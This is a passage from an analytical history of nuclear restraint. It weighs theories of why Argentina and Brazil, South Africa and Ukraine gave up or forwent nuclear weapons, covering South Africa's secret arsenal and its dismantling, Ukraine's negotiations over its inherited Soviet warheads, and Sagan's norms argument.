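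The theory best fits the events of 1990. After years of talks, both governments accepted binding commitments within months of starting radical economic reforms. Menem put the nuclear programme, which the navy had protected for more than 35 years, under a planning director whose main aim was to privatise it.

Solingen's theory explains the preceding decade less well. Argentina's secret enrichment began under Videla, whose economy minister, José Martínez de Hoz, favoured open markets and wanted to rein in the nuclear programme, but the navy was strong enough to protect it. Sarney went to Pilcaniyeu only months after suspending payments on Brazil's foreign debt, which was the opposite of courting foreign banks. Solingen saw moderate progress in the 1980s on both economic reform and nuclear cooperation, but she wrote before historians had seen the cables, which show that Alfonsín was already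 proposing mutual inspections in 1985. Her theory explains when the two governments made binding commitments better than it explains why they started talking.

Solingen's argument was also hard to apply in advance. Menem belonged to the party Perón founded, whose supporters came largely from the inward-looking camp, and in 1989 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published two articles warning that nuclear cooperation might go backwards. Anyone who had predicted his nuclear policy from his party would have been wrong. In *Author's Response*, a later reply to reviewers, Solingen puts more emphasis on leaders and on whether they seek to hold power through growth in the world economy. This fits Menem better, though observers could be sure of his economic strategy only after he took office.

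Lack of money is a simpler explanation, but it is incomplete. Both countries had huge debts and high inflation, and their nuclear budgets were shrinking well before 1990. Nuclear spending also became harder to defend after the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and at Goiânia in Brazil in 1987, where a stolen radioactive source contaminated many people. But Pakistan and North Korea paid for a bomb despite being poor. A shortage of money forces a government to choose what to cut, and Solingen's theory helps explain why Argentina and Brazil chose to cut nuclear plants.

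### Threats, generals and American pressure

A realist can say that Argentina and Brazil did not build bombs because neither seriously threatened the other. They had not fought a war against each other since 1828, apart from Brazil's intervention in an Argentine civil conflict in the 1850s. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) similarly concludes that their rivalry was political and never became nuclear.

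Spektor describes other scholars who see more danger in the late 1970s. They regard the two programmes as a security dilemma, in which each side's precautions alarm the other. They argue that Argentina turned to cooperation because it could no longer compete with Brazil after economic decline, a near-war with Chile in 1978 and defeat by Britain in 1982. But Brazil's generals also felt weak, with rising debts and growing public pressure to give up power. And Argentina was already interested in mutual inspections in 1977, before the crisis with Chile and the war with Britain.

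The war of 1982 is the hardest event for the security model to explain. Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in April and surrendered in June to Britain, which had nuclear weapons. Some Argentine officers then discussed whether nuclear weapons could help secure the islands, and Alfonsín called the British base there a threat to his country. Yet his government opened Argentina's most sensitive plants to Brazil. A realist could answer that a bomb was years away, would not have retaken the islands and might have provoked an attack before it was ready, much as Debs and Monteiro's theory would suggest. This is reasonable, but it means explaining Argentina's restraint both by the lack of a threat from Brazil and by the strength of the threat from Britain.

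The model also does not easily explain why two countries with so little to fear from each other spent heavily on unsafeguarded enrichment. Solingen doubts that the model is useful for Argentina and Brazil even as a first approximation.

Democracy came too late to explain the start of cooperation, because generals had already settled the dispute over the Paraná River and signed the 1980 nuclear agreement. It mattered later, because Alfonsín wanted civilian control of the nuclear programme and an end to Argentina's isolation after the dictatorship and the Falklands War. His government made the most far-reaching proposals.

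By cutting off fuel and technology, the Carter administration gave Argentina and Brazil a shared grievance and a reason to build secret plants, which encouraged the self-reliance it was trying to prevent. The United States also had less to withhold in South America than in South Korea. Spektor concludes that the two countries designed their cooperation largely to protect themselves from the United States and the wider non-proliferation system.

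American officials gradually accepted mutual inspections as a substitute for the NPT. In January 1984 one told an Argentine diplomat that relations "would improve substantially" if Argentina and Brazil renounced nuclear explosives and adopted such a system. Washington later helped pay to train their inspectors. This approach probably achieved more than the earlier denials, because it let the two governments reassure others without signing a treaty they had opposed for years.

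### Restraint without the treaty

Argentina and Brazil held back from building nuclear weapons while rejecting the NPT, the treaty that states the norm against them, which is awkward for the norms model. As in Sweden, joining the treaty confirmed a choice that the government had already made. A researcher who used NPT membership to measure acceptance of the norm would have misclassified both countries for more than 25 years.

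However, they objected mainly to the treaty's unequal terms. Oliveira and Do Canto, two ABACC officials, write in *ABACC, un ejemplo de integración y transparencia* (2014) that the two countries needed a common system of control because they regarded the NPT as discriminatory and harmful to states without nuclear weapons. Under that system, each side inspects the other on the same terms. A supporter of the norms model could therefore argue that both governments accepted the rule against building bombs but not the exemption for five states. Brazil's 1988 constitution, which limits nuclear activity to peaceful purposes, supports this reading.

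Brazil would not give up the right to set off a nuclear explosion until 1990, which is hard to reconcile with a deep belief that nuclear explosives were illegitimate. Argentina's record fits such a belief better, since it had agreed to a joint renunciation in 1984. In both countries, the foreign ministries pressed hardest for cooperation, because they had to deal with the diplomatic effects of isolation. The nonproliferation norm seems to have influenced the two governments less by convincing them than by making other countries suspicious of any state outside the nonproliferation system, which then lost technology and investment.

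Neither country dropped its objections after joining the NPT. In 2004 Brazil opened an industrial enrichment plant at Resende but would not let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges, saying it had to protect industrial secrets. Both countries also refused the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider rights of access. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of exporting states whose restrictions had helped bring the two countries together, agreed to treat the Quadripartite Agreement as a provisional alternative to the protocol for sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology.

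## 1971–1993: South Africa builds six weapons and destroys them

Like Argentina and Brazil, South Africa stayed out of the NPT for more than twenty years, but it went further than either and built six nuclear weapons, which it then dismantled in secret. It is the only state to have built its own nuclear arsenal and given it up.

Historians of the programme rely heavily on later accounts by a small circle of insiders, because officials destroyed an estimated 12,000 documents, according to South African History Online. The insiders had reasons to play down the bomb. Mark Bell's *Apartheid and Aggression* notes that renouncing the weapons was a core part of the country's effort to regain acceptance abroad. The documents that survive in South African, British and American archives are the best evidence of why the programme ended.

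### From mining explosives to weapons

South Africa mined large amounts of uranium, and by 1969 its scientists had encouraging results with their own method of enriching it. In 1971 the country began building a pilot enrichment plant, the Y Plant, near Pretoria. According to Stumpf (1995), a nuclear official who later ran the dismantling of the weapons, the minister of mines also approved a preliminary study that year of nuclear explosives for civil engineering, which the United States was then developing. In 1974 the scientists reported that South Africa could make such explosives, and Prime Minister John Vorster approved a secret programme and an underground test site.

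Accounts differ on what Vorster thought he was approving. Stumpf writes that the programme was officially peaceful until about 1977. F. W. de Klerk, the president who ended the programme, told parliament in his *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993) that the government had decided on a nuclear deterrent as early as 1974. A 1983 American intelligence report, cited in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, dates the formal start of a weapons programme to 1973.

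The year of the decision matters because in April 1974 army officers overthrew the Portuguese dictatorship, whose colonies of Angola and Mozambique had shielded South Africa from hostile governments to the north. Both became independent in 1975, and Cuban troops with Soviet weapons arrived in Angola. The coup could have prompted a decision in 1974 but not one in 1973, and the research began in 1971, when Portugal still ruled both colonies.

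Some officers were considering nuclear weapons by 1975. *Israel and the South African Bomb* (Liberman, 2004) discusses a defence force document from that year which recommended acquiring nuclear-armed Jericho missiles. The document supports earlier accounts that Israel had offered to sell the missiles, and makes it more credible that the offer included warheads.

By 1977 South African scientists had built a device, but the Y Plant had not yet produced any highly enriched uranium to put in it. They planned a "cold test" in the Kalahari Desert, using depleted uranium to check the mechanism without a nuclear explosion. In August the Soviet Union spotted the test site and alerted the United States. Under intense diplomatic pressure, Vorster abandoned the site that month.

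South Africa's position abroad then deteriorated rapidly, as van Wyk and Möser recount in *1989 in South(ern) Africa* (2019). The UN imposed an arms embargo, and the country lost its seat on the IAEA's board. The United States had refused in 1976 to send fuel for a South African research reactor, although South Africa had paid in advance. Under a law passed in 1978, it also blocked fuel for the Koeberg power station. Stumpf thinks these measures removed what little leverage Washington had. By the end of 1978 South Africa had little American nuclear trade left to lose, whereas South Korea in 1975 could still lose an American reactor loan.

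Vorster approved a strategy for a nuclear deterrent in April 1978. P. W. Botha, who replaced him that September, set up a secret cabinet committee to direct the programme. In 1979 the government made Armscor, the state arms company, mainly responsible for designing and building the weapons. The nuclear scientists continued to supply uranium and theoretical advice.

### Six bombs and a plan to involve the West

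All six weapons were gun-type bombs, in which an explosive charge fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another to start a chain reaction. The Hiroshima bomb used the same design and had worked without a prior test, so André Buys, who later chaired Armscor's working group on nuclear strategy, saw no need to test South Africa's.

This simple design needs a lot of uranium, and the Y Plant produced it slowly. In August 1979 a chemical reaction in the plant's process gas stopped the supply of highly enriched uranium for almost two years. South Africa had its first device with a uranium core in November 1979. Armscor finished its first weapon in December 1982 and then built fewer than one a year. In September 1985 Botha confirmed a limit of seven weapons and restricted work on more advanced designs mainly to theory. Stumpf estimated that the programme cost less than 680 million rand,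 or about $200 million at 1995 exchange rates.

The strategy had three stages. At first South Africa would neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons. If Soviet-backed forces threatened its territory, it would privately tell the United States or another major power that it had the weapons. If no help came, it would announce its capability or explode a device underground. South Africa meant the weapons to make the West intervene, because American leaders would want to prevent an open test. Narang calls this a catalytic posture.

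De Klerk told parliament that South Africa had never intended to use the weapons, and Stumpf writes that nobody foresaw using them on the battlefield. But Buys recalls that planners discussed exploding a bomb over the ocean, about a thousand kilometres south of the country, if an underground test failed to stop an attack. He says they also debated using nuclear weapons against troops who crossed the border, though politicians never approved it.

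The plan assumed that Washington would respond to a nuclear threat by helping South Africa. That assumption was open to doubt, because in 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union had worked together to stop a South African test. South Africa's foreign ministry later objected that even confirming the weapons' existence might provoke the superpowers into pre-emptive action.

Several former officials have since said the bomb was useless. David Steward, who became de Klerk's chief of staff, called the idea of gaining political leverage from it "completely cock-eyed". Bell disagrees, arguing that South African leaders wanted to fight more aggressively in Angola but feared that the Soviet Union would send more forces, and that the bomb gave them a way to control this risk. He counts three major operations in Angola in the three years before South Africa had a testable device and 14 in the three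 years after, many of them deeper inside the country.

A change of leadership also explains the increase more simply. The cautious Vorster left office in 1978, and Botha and his defence minister, Magnus Malan, adopted a more aggressive strategy in 1979, before the first device had its uranium. Bell has better evidence that the weapons affected the Cubans. Fidel Castro wrote that his troops advanced at night in groups of no more than 1,000 men because the enemy might use nuclear weapons. Even so, Cuba kept sending reinforcements, and its force in Angola eventually reached 50,000.

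The programme began for both domestic and security reasons. Scientists had an enrichment process and a fashionable civilian use for it before there was a threat from Angola, which fits the domestic politics model. The security argument became much stronger after 1975, because South Africa faced Soviet-backed forces and had no ally it could rely on. *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (Liberman 2001) argues that the security model correctly but only weakly predicts that South Africa would build weapons, because the threat was remote and a nuclear deterrent had limited use.

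### Dismantling in secret

By 1987 the fighting in Angola had grown into a standoff between two small armies with heavy artillery and modern weapons. That year South African officials returned to the Kalahari site, inspected the shafts and built a shed over one of them, because a test was still part of the strategy. South Africa never moved beyond the first stage of that strategy.

In July 1988, during peace talks, South Africa asked the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to discuss its joining the NPT. An American assessment from that year, summarised in NonPro Archive's *South Africa* (2023), reported that Botha saw benefits in the treaty but feared a backlash in the coming municipal elections. The assessment considered South Africa unlikely to give up its weapons capability even if it joined. On 22 December, South Africa, Angola and Cuba signed an agreement under which the Cuban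 troops would withdraw and Namibia, which South Africa had controlled, would become independent.

Botha had a stroke in January 1989 and resigned in August. De Klerk became acting president. Soon after his election in September, he ordered officials to study how to dismantle the weapons and join the NPT. They reported in November, and he approved the plan in principle. The Y Plant closed on 1 February 1990. The next day de Klerk announced that he would release Nelson Mandela and legalise the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against apartheid. He confirmed the dismantling orders in writing on 26 February.

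A committee under Stumpf spent several months writing safety and security procedures, and its staff began dismantling the first weapon in July 1990. They melted down the casings, recast the uranium for storage and destroyed the blueprints. De Klerk appointed W. L. Mouton, a professor of nuclear physics, to check that the staff had accounted for every gram of nuclear material and destroyed all the hardware and design information.

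The work was essentially complete by the end of June 1991, and South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July. The last of the weapons uranium went back to the Atomic Energy Corporation on the night of 5–6 September. Ten days later South Africa signed its safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

### Disclosure and inspection

South Africa did not tell the IAEA that it had built a bomb. Stumpf argues that it did not have to, because the treaty applies only from the date a state joins, and the agreement required a list of existing nuclear materials and facilities rather than an account of past programmes. South Africa supplied the list on 30 October 1991. In September 1992, after many inspections, the IAEA reported that it had found nothing to suggest the list was incomplete. It could reach that conclusion without knowing that some of the uranium had come from weapons.

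The ANC and the US government still suspected South Africa of hiding bomb components and understating its stock of enriched uranium, and Iraq had recently run a secret weapons programme while a member of the NPT. On 24 March 1993 de Klerk told parliament about the six weapons and offered the IAEA full access to the facilities and their records. When reporters asked about years of official denials, he answered, "It wasn't a lie", according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs*. He said the aim had been to keep people guessing.

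The hardest part of the inspection was establishing how much highly enriched uranium the Y Plant had made. All the uranium-235 that went into the plant should have come out in its enriched products, depleted waste or gas losses. But the waste, which filled more than 270 cylinders, contained far more uranium-235 than the enriched product did, and nobody had measured the amount precisely. If the waste held 1,500 kilograms of uranium-235, for example, a 2 percent measurement error would amount to 30 kilograms, enough for a bomb.

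The inspectors therefore spent 21 months comparing the plant's daily operating records with its declared output. In September 1993 the IAEA found it reasonable to conclude that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced. This finding cannot rule out a small hidden stock, but the inspectors could hardly have reached it without the plant's records and its operators' help.

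Experts also visited the former weapons facilities, confirmed that South Africa had destroyed the hardware or converted the equipment to other uses, and supervised the destruction of the two test shafts. According to an American note from that March in NonPro Archive's *South Africa* (1993), they could not examine the weapon drawings or computer software, which South Africa said it had already destroyed. Destroying the designs kept them from others who might want to build a bomb, but also removed evidence that would have helped the inspectors.

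### Why de Klerk gave the weapons up

Liberman interviewed dozens of South African policymakers and compared explanations based on security, bureaucratic politics and international pressure. He found evidence for each, but thought the case could not be used to choose between them because their predictions were weak and overlapped. Later archival work allows a somewhat firmer conclusion.

The order of events broadly supports the security model, since the agreement on Angola and Namibia preceded de Klerk's review by about nine months. According to MacKinnon's book review, *Robin E. Möser. Disarming Apartheid* (2025), Möser, who worked in several archives and interviewed de Klerk, treats the fading Soviet and Cuban threat as the main thing that made disarmament possible.

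The timing fits less well on closer inspection. Botha remained president for almost eight months after the agreement and kept the weapons, though he was ill for part of that time. De Klerk later cited the fall of the Berlin Wall as a reason for his decision. But the Wall fell on 9 November 1989, about two months after he ordered the review, so it could have strengthened his case but did not prompt the review. De Klerk told Möser in 2017 that the changed situation had "robbed those who might have been against my decision" of their arguments. On that account, he already wanted to get rid of the weapons, and the lower threat made it easier to persuade the generals.

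A foreign ministry memorandum from September 1988 also weakens the case that the threat was the sole cause. Van Wyk and Möser found it in the diplomatic archives and think that the foreign minister, Pik Botha, or his director-general wrote it. Armscor wanted to continue developing the weapons until they were ready for tactical and strategic use, but the ministry asked against whom South Africa could use a nuclear weapon in such a sparsely populated region. It also pointed out that years of hinting at a bomb had not stopped ANC attacks, boycotts or sanctions. The ministry made these arguments three months before the agreement to withdraw Cuban troops, and they did not depend on that withdrawal.

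The ministry had little influence while P. W. Botha was in good health, because he relied on the armed forces and the intelligence services. It gained influence by negotiating the 1988 settlement, and gained more when de Klerk took over. Armscor had also lost interest in nuclear weapons by 1989 because it saw a better future in satellites and conventional delivery systems. As in Sweden, the organisation that might have defended the programme had other work to do. De Klerk recalled that none of his colleagues strongly opposed him.

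A more specific domestic explanation is that the white government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to the ANC. The timing is consistent with this, since de Klerk ended the programme before he legalised the ANC. At a lunch on 14 November 1989, Atomic Energy Corporation officials told the foreign ministry that they wanted South Africa to join the NPT quickly because the ANC might come to power. Niel Barnard, then head of the intelligence service, later said he had worried about the weapons because Mandela was close to Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi.

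These sources show what some officials feared but reveal little about de Klerk's own reasons. Stumpf said he never got the impression that de Klerk expected the ANC to act irresponsibly with the bombs, only that de Klerk thought they would complicate an already difficult transfer of power. MacKinnon reports that Möser found no evidence, in archives or interviews, that fear of an ANC arsenal caused the disarmament. MacKinnon also criticises Möser for paying little attention to the ANC, whose own records might reveal more about the negotiations. This explanation also fits poorly with the decision by de Klerk's government to keep the highly enriched uranium. The ANC government inherited it and still holds a significant amount. A government determined to deny the ANC a bomb would have had good reason to send the uranium abroad, although IAEA inspections made it harder to misuse.

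The wish to end South Africa's isolation has the most consistent support in the documents as a motive for disarmament. In the 1988 memorandum, the foreign ministry argued that the country would gain more pride from being "a respected member of the international community" than from relying on a bomb. De Klerk recalled that Pik Botha advised him to improve relations with the world by releasing Mandela and giving up the weapons. According to Stumpf, officials had long believed that joining the NPT would bring few benefits while apartheid lasted. De Klerk's reforms therefore made disarmament more valuable, which helps explain why he pursued both at once.

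De Klerk was in no hurry to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which South Africa joined about twenty months after he had decided to scrap the weapons. His government wanted to use its signature to regain its place in the IAEA. It also wanted neighbouring states to sign so that it could present the treaty as a success, and the United States and the Soviet Union pressed them to do so. De Klerk also feared that right-wing whites would call the treaty a sell-out. Möser's *Disarming Apartheid* (2024) describes how foreign ministry officials revised their strategy so that he could defend the treaty to domestic opponents.

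Such bargaining suggests that the government cared more about what South Africa would gain from acceptance than about whether nuclear weapons were wrong. De Klerk has also claimed moral misgivings, saying that it would have been unspeakable to destroy a neighbour's city. But Botha put him on the secret committee in 1978 as minister of mines, so any doubts he had did not keep him from serving in the government that built the bombs. Purkitt and Burgess (2002), in *South Africa's Nuclear Decisions*, criticised Liberman for leaving out political psychology, which would include such beliefs. There is too little evidence from before 1989 to tell how much de Klerk's beliefs mattered.

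The most convincing explanation is that de Klerk saw the weapons as an obstacle to his wider plan to negotiate an end to apartheid and restore relations with other countries. The end of the war in Angola weakened the case for keeping them, and some officials also wanted to keep the bomb from the ANC. Stumpf concluded more simply that a state which builds weapons because of a threat may give them up when the threat disappears. That is true of the strategy adopted in 1978, but it leaves out the research that began before the threat and the foreign ministry's objections while Cuban troops were still in Angola.

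### What other nuclear states could learn from it

South Africa's arsenal was unusually easy to give up. It was small and cheap, and because it was secret, no politician had to defend its loss to voters who were proud of it. No branch of the armed forces had been built around it. Its main purpose was to draw the United States into a regional war, and that war was over. If Bell is right that the weapons were useful in Angola, de Klerk gave up more than former officials admit, but Bell also argues that they had lost most of their use by 1989.

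Unlike South Africa when it disarmed, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still have enemies that their weapons are meant to deter. A leader who proposed dismantling the weapons could also expect strong opposition from the armed forces. South Africa's example is weak evidence of whether such a state would disarm while the danger remained. It is more relevant to a state whose main conflict has ended and whose new leaders want something that the weapons prevent them from getting.

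Outsiders may also struggle to offer such a state enough in return. Most sanctions on South Africa were a response to apartheid, so giving up the bomb could not by itself end them. Möser (2025) concludes in *Disarmament dividend* that a promise to lift sanctions is unlikely to stop proliferation in a country sanctioned for several reasons. The United States lifted its nuclear sanctions after South Africa joined the NPT, but the country's wider return to international life depended on ending white rule, which de Klerk had already decided to negotiate.

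## 1990–1996: Ukraine's inherited arsenal and the case for norms

Unlike South Africa, which had built the six weapons it gave up, Ukraine gave up several thousand that it had inherited from the Soviet Union and never had the power to launch. In 1996, Sagan argued that shared beliefs about proper conduct can shape nuclear policy, and Ukraine was his main example of restraint. The example supports his argument only to the extent that Ukraine had a real choice, which depends on what it could have done with the weapons.

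### What Ukraine held and who could launch it

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 long-range bombers with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles, and some 2,600 smaller, shorter-range tactical weapons. Budjeryn (2022), who worked in archives in the former Soviet Union and the United States, gives these figures in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*. Steven Pifer, a former US ambassador to Ukraine, said in a lecture reported in the Wilson Center's *The Trilateral Process* that Ukraine's strategic arsenal was larger than those of Britain, France and China combined.

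Only two people had the authority to launch these weapons: President Boris Yeltsin of Russia and Marshal Evgenii Shaposhnikov, who commanded the joint forces of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), the loose association that replaced the Soviet Union. Underground cables ran from the missile bases directly to Moscow.

Ukraine gained physical custody of much of the arsenal. By mid-1993 troops who had sworn loyalty to Ukraine guarded its four central warhead stores, although the top missile commanders kept their Soviet oath until early 1994. Ukraine could therefore stop Russia from taking the warheads, but it could not fire them. In April 1992 the head of a firm that designed missile guidance systems told Ukraine's Defence Council that the country would need Russia's agreement even to add a button to block a launch.

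In the Arms Control Today interview *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (2022), Budjeryn said that Ukraine could have established control over the weapons with some effort. It would then have had to maintain and eventually replace the warheads, but it had no plants to make warheads or fissile material. The missiles also suited the Soviet Union's purposes better than Ukraine's, because with ranges of 10,000 kilometres or more they could have threatened few targets in Russia except those in the far east, such as Vladivostok.

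The objection about range is weaker than the one about warheads. Ukraine also had cruise missiles on its bombers, and its Pivdenmash factory in Dnipropetrovsk had built 46 of the intercontinental missiles, the SS-24s, and could presumably have built shorter-range ones. But Ukraine depended on Russia to service the warheads. The chief designer of the bureau that worked with Pivdenmash pointed out that Russia also depended on the factory to maintain missiles deployed in Russia. He suggested using this as leverage, but even he wanted Ukraine to eventually replace its SS-24s with conventional weapons.

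### From a non-nuclear pledge to a claim of ownership

Before it became independent, Ukraine promised to forgo nuclear weapons. In July 1990 its parliament, the Rada, voted 355 to 4 to adopt a declaration of sovereignty under which Ukraine would become a neutral state and would not accept, produce or acquire nuclear weapons. Ukraine also tried to join the NPT that year, while still a Soviet republic, but Moscow refused.

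The pledge had two main sources. The 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station and Moscow's handling of it had turned many Ukrainians against both nuclear technology and Soviet rule. Some leaders also saw the weapons as an obstacle to independence, because they tied Ukraine to the Soviet military. Volodymyr Vasylenko, a diplomat who helped draft the declaration, said that by being a nuclear power "we could not attain full independence".

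The coup attempt in Moscow in August 1991 made Ukraine's leaders more cautious. Blair (1993) reports in *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash* that the plotters sent the commander of the Soviet ground forces to Kyiv with an ultimatum to obey the new regime or face the army. Ukraine declared independence on 24 August and soon claimed all Soviet property on its territory. In October the Rada confirmed that Ukraine would be non-nuclear. A Wilson Center account attributes this decision to the need for diplomatic recognition. The United States and its NATO allies would recognise the new states only if they pledged to disarm and join the NPT.

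In December 1991 President Leonid Kravchuk agreed to send all tactical weapons to Russia by the middle of 1992 and to eliminate the strategic ones by 1994. But Ukraine and Russia were already quarrelling over how to divide the Soviet armed forces, and in February 1992 crews flew six bombers from a Ukrainian base to Russia and did not bring them back. In March Kravchuk announced that he had stopped the shipments because he could not be sure that Russia was destroying the warheads. He resumed them in April after Yeltsin agreed to a way to verify the destruction, and Ukraine met the mid-1992 deadline for the tactical weapons. Meanwhile, the Rada had for the first time demanded security guarantees in return for disarming.

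The United States also needed Ukraine's cooperation on START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their long-range nuclear forces. Inspectors could not reach the missiles in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan without those countries' consent. In May 1992 the three states signed the Lisbon Protocol with the United States and Russia, which made them parties to START as successors of the Soviet Union. In return, they promised to join the NPT as non-nuclear states "in the shortest possible time".

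The protocol did not settle who owned the warheads in the meantime. In December 1992 Ukraine's foreign ministry argued that Ukraine owned all their components but had chosen not to seek control over them. The NPT had no category for a state that owned warheads without controlling them. Sinovets and Budjeryn describe how many Western officials took the claim as a sign that Ukraine wanted a deterrent. In *Looking Back*, Budjeryn instead traces the claim to Ukraine's wish to deal with Russia as an equal heir to the Soviet Union.

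Ukrainians disagreed about what ownership should mean. Kravchuk wanted recognition and compensation for what Ukraine was giving up. A group in the Rada led by Yuri Kostenko, the environment minister, wanted to keep the 46 SS-24s until Ukraine had another way to protect itself. Leonid Kuchma, the prime minister and a former director of Pivdenmash, also favoured keeping them for a time. All of them said Ukraine would eventually disarm completely.

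In polls cited by Sagan, public support for keeping the weapons rose from 18 percent in May 1992 to 36 percent in March 1993, and to as much as 45 percent that summer. During this period Ukraine was arguing with Russia over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet based there. Russia would promise to respect Ukraine's borders only "within the borders of the CIS", which Ukraine rejected because it made the promise depend on CIS membership.

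### Money, fuel and promises

In September 1992 Kostenko set out the conditions he thought Ukraine should insist on. Other states should recognise its ownership of the weapons, the United States should pay for dismantling them, Ukraine should get back the uranium and plutonium in the warheads, and the nuclear powers should guarantee its security. That autumn Washington earmarked $175 million to help Ukraine disarm. But by the end of the year it had made clear that it would make no binding commitment to defend Ukraine and would provide neither aid nor assurances until Ukraine joined the NPT.

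Ukraine's talks with Russia broke down in September 1993 at Massandra, in Crimea. The Russian draft protocol required Ukraine to transfer all its nuclear warheads, while the Ukrainians wanted it to cover only those under START, which in their view left out the SS-24s. In November the Rada ratified START but rejected the obligation to join the NPT. It agreed to give up only 36 percent of the missiles and bombers and 42 percent of the warheads.

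The Clinton administration had already offered to mediate and now stepped up its efforts. On 14 January 1994 Bill Clinton, Kravchuk and Yeltsin signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow, under which Ukraine would transfer its warheads to Russia for elimination. According to Pifer, Ukraine would receive security assurances, compensation for the uranium and American help with dismantling the missiles, silos and bombers. Russia would provide the compensation as fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations, and the United States would cover the cost. A secret annex extended the compensation to the tactical weapons Ukraine had already handed over. By agreeing to compensation, Russia and the United States in effect accepted that the warheads had been Ukraine's to give up.

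In February the Rada withdrew its conditions on START, but it did not join the NPT. Kuchma became president in July. In August he visited a missile base and said he intended to keep the SS-24s with conventional warheads. But Ukraine had hyperinflation and needed loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), in which the United States had great influence. When an American official came to Kyiv in September to argue for the NPT, he found that Ukraine's leaders had already decided to join. They still wanted the security assurances in a separate document, and the United States agreed.

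The Rada voted to join the NPT on 16 November 1994. It declared that Ukraine would regard any use or threat of force by a nuclear state against its territory as "extraordinary circumstances" that endangered its supreme interests. This wording came from the treaty's withdrawal clause. On 5 December Kuchma and the leaders of the United States, Britain and Russia signed the assurances in Budapest. Budjeryn dates the last shipment of warheads to May 1996, while Sagan writes only that all were gone by June.

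### Belarus and Kazakhstan

Belarus inherited 81 mobile missiles with one warhead each, but it wanted to get rid of them. Fallout from Chernobyl had contaminated about a fifth of its territory, and most of its leaders were content to rely on Russia. Belarus voted to join the NPT in February 1993 without asking for anything first. President Alexander Lukashenko interrupted the missiles' removal in 1995 because he hoped for a union with Russia, but the last ones left in November 1996. Kazakhstan had 104 missiles with 1,040 warheads, and the main Soviet test site. In the spring of 1992 President Nursultan Nazarbayev claimed that Kazakhstan was a "temporary" nuclear state under the NPT, since the Soviet Union had tested weapons there long before the treaty's cut-off date of 1967. The United States replied that the treaty allowed no such status. In May Nazarbayev signed a collective security treaty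 with Russia, then went to Washington and promised to disarm. He was also seeking American investment, including a large oil deal with Chevron. Kazakhstan joined the NPT in December 1993.

The security model fits Kazakhstan fairly well, because the country disarmed after securing an alliance with a nuclear power. Ukraine refused a similar arrangement with Russia and could not get one from the United States.

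### Sagan's contrast cases

Ukraine illustrates Sagan's complaint that realists work backwards from a nuclear decision to a threat, or a fading threat, that would explain it. Some scholars attributed Ukraine's disarmament to American guarantees and to its close ties to Moscow, which supposedly kept Ukrainians from seeing Russia as a great danger. Other realists had argued in 1993 that Russia seriously threatened Ukraine's independence and that keeping the weapons was the only rational response. A theory that can account for both outcomes does little to explain why one of them happened.

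Sagan used India as his example of domestic politics. He argued that if India had needed a bomb to answer China's 1964 test, it could have built one by the mid-to-late 1960s. Its leaders debated the matter for years instead. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed a weapons programme, partly because he expected it to cost $42–84 million. Homi Bhabha, the head of the atomic energy commission, said that 50 bombs would cost less than $21 million, excluding the reactors and separation plants. Shastri compromised by approving research that would let India explode a device within six months of a decision. Bhabha's successor, Vikram Sarabhai, then stopped the work. After Sarabhai died in 1971, the scientists who wanted a test lobbied Indira Gandhi.

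When India tested its device in May 1974, Gandhi's government was facing a recession, riots and a railway strike. A poll the next month found that 91 percent of literate adults had heard of the test, and 90 percent of those were proud of it. Support for Gandhi rose by a third, but the polling institute also credited her firm handling of the strike. Even if the test made her more popular, that does not prove she ordered it for that purpose, and Sagan criticises much the same kind of inference from result to motive. His stronger evidence is the ten-year delay before the test and the absence of any systematic weapons programme afterwards.

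Sagan used France as his example of a state that sought nuclear weapons for prestige. France began secret weapons research in December 1954 and started to fund a prototype in May 1955, before the Suez crisis of 1956, to which realists often trace the French bomb. In that crisis, American and Soviet pressure forced France to withdraw from Egypt, along with Britain, which already had nuclear weapons. Sagan also asked why West Germany, Italy, Belgium and other European states that faced the same Soviet threat did not build bombs. He argued that French leaders wanted the weapon to restore their country's rank after the Second World War and the loss of its empire. When a military strategist sent Charles de Gaulle a book on nuclear doctrine, de Gaulle replied that the only important question was whether France would remain France.

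The comparison with West Germany is weaker than Sagan suggested, since West Germany also wanted a bomb and the United States pressed it hard to forgo one. De Gaulle also made a plain security argument when he asked President Eisenhower whether future American presidents would risk their own cities to save Paris. The dates of the French decisions count against Suez as the cause, but they do not rule out an earlier fear of the Soviet Union.

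### How the NPT shaped Ukraine's choice

Sagan contrasted France in the 1950s with Ukraine in the 1990s. He argued that the NPT had changed what having a bomb meant for a country's standing between those decades, and he described four ways this affected Kyiv.

Ukraine first used its non-nuclear pledge to support its claim to sovereignty. The Rada had passed the pledge with little debate, but anyone who later wanted to keep the weapons had to explain why Ukraine should break its word, so many asked only to delay disarmament. The NPT also meant that the obvious comparisons for a nuclear-armed Ukraine were North Korea, Iraq and Iran, whereas without the treaty it might have been grouped with France and China. Officials in Kyiv argued that disarming would do more for the country's reputation than keeping the weapons.

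Sagan called economic pressure "clearly critical" but thought it depended on the NPT. A shared rule made it easier for Western governments to threaten sanctions together and harder for any one of them to break ranks. It also made American money easier for Ukrainians to accept, because they could regard it as help in keeping an international commitment. Without the NPT, it would have looked as if a foreign government were buying their weapons.

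### Testing the claim

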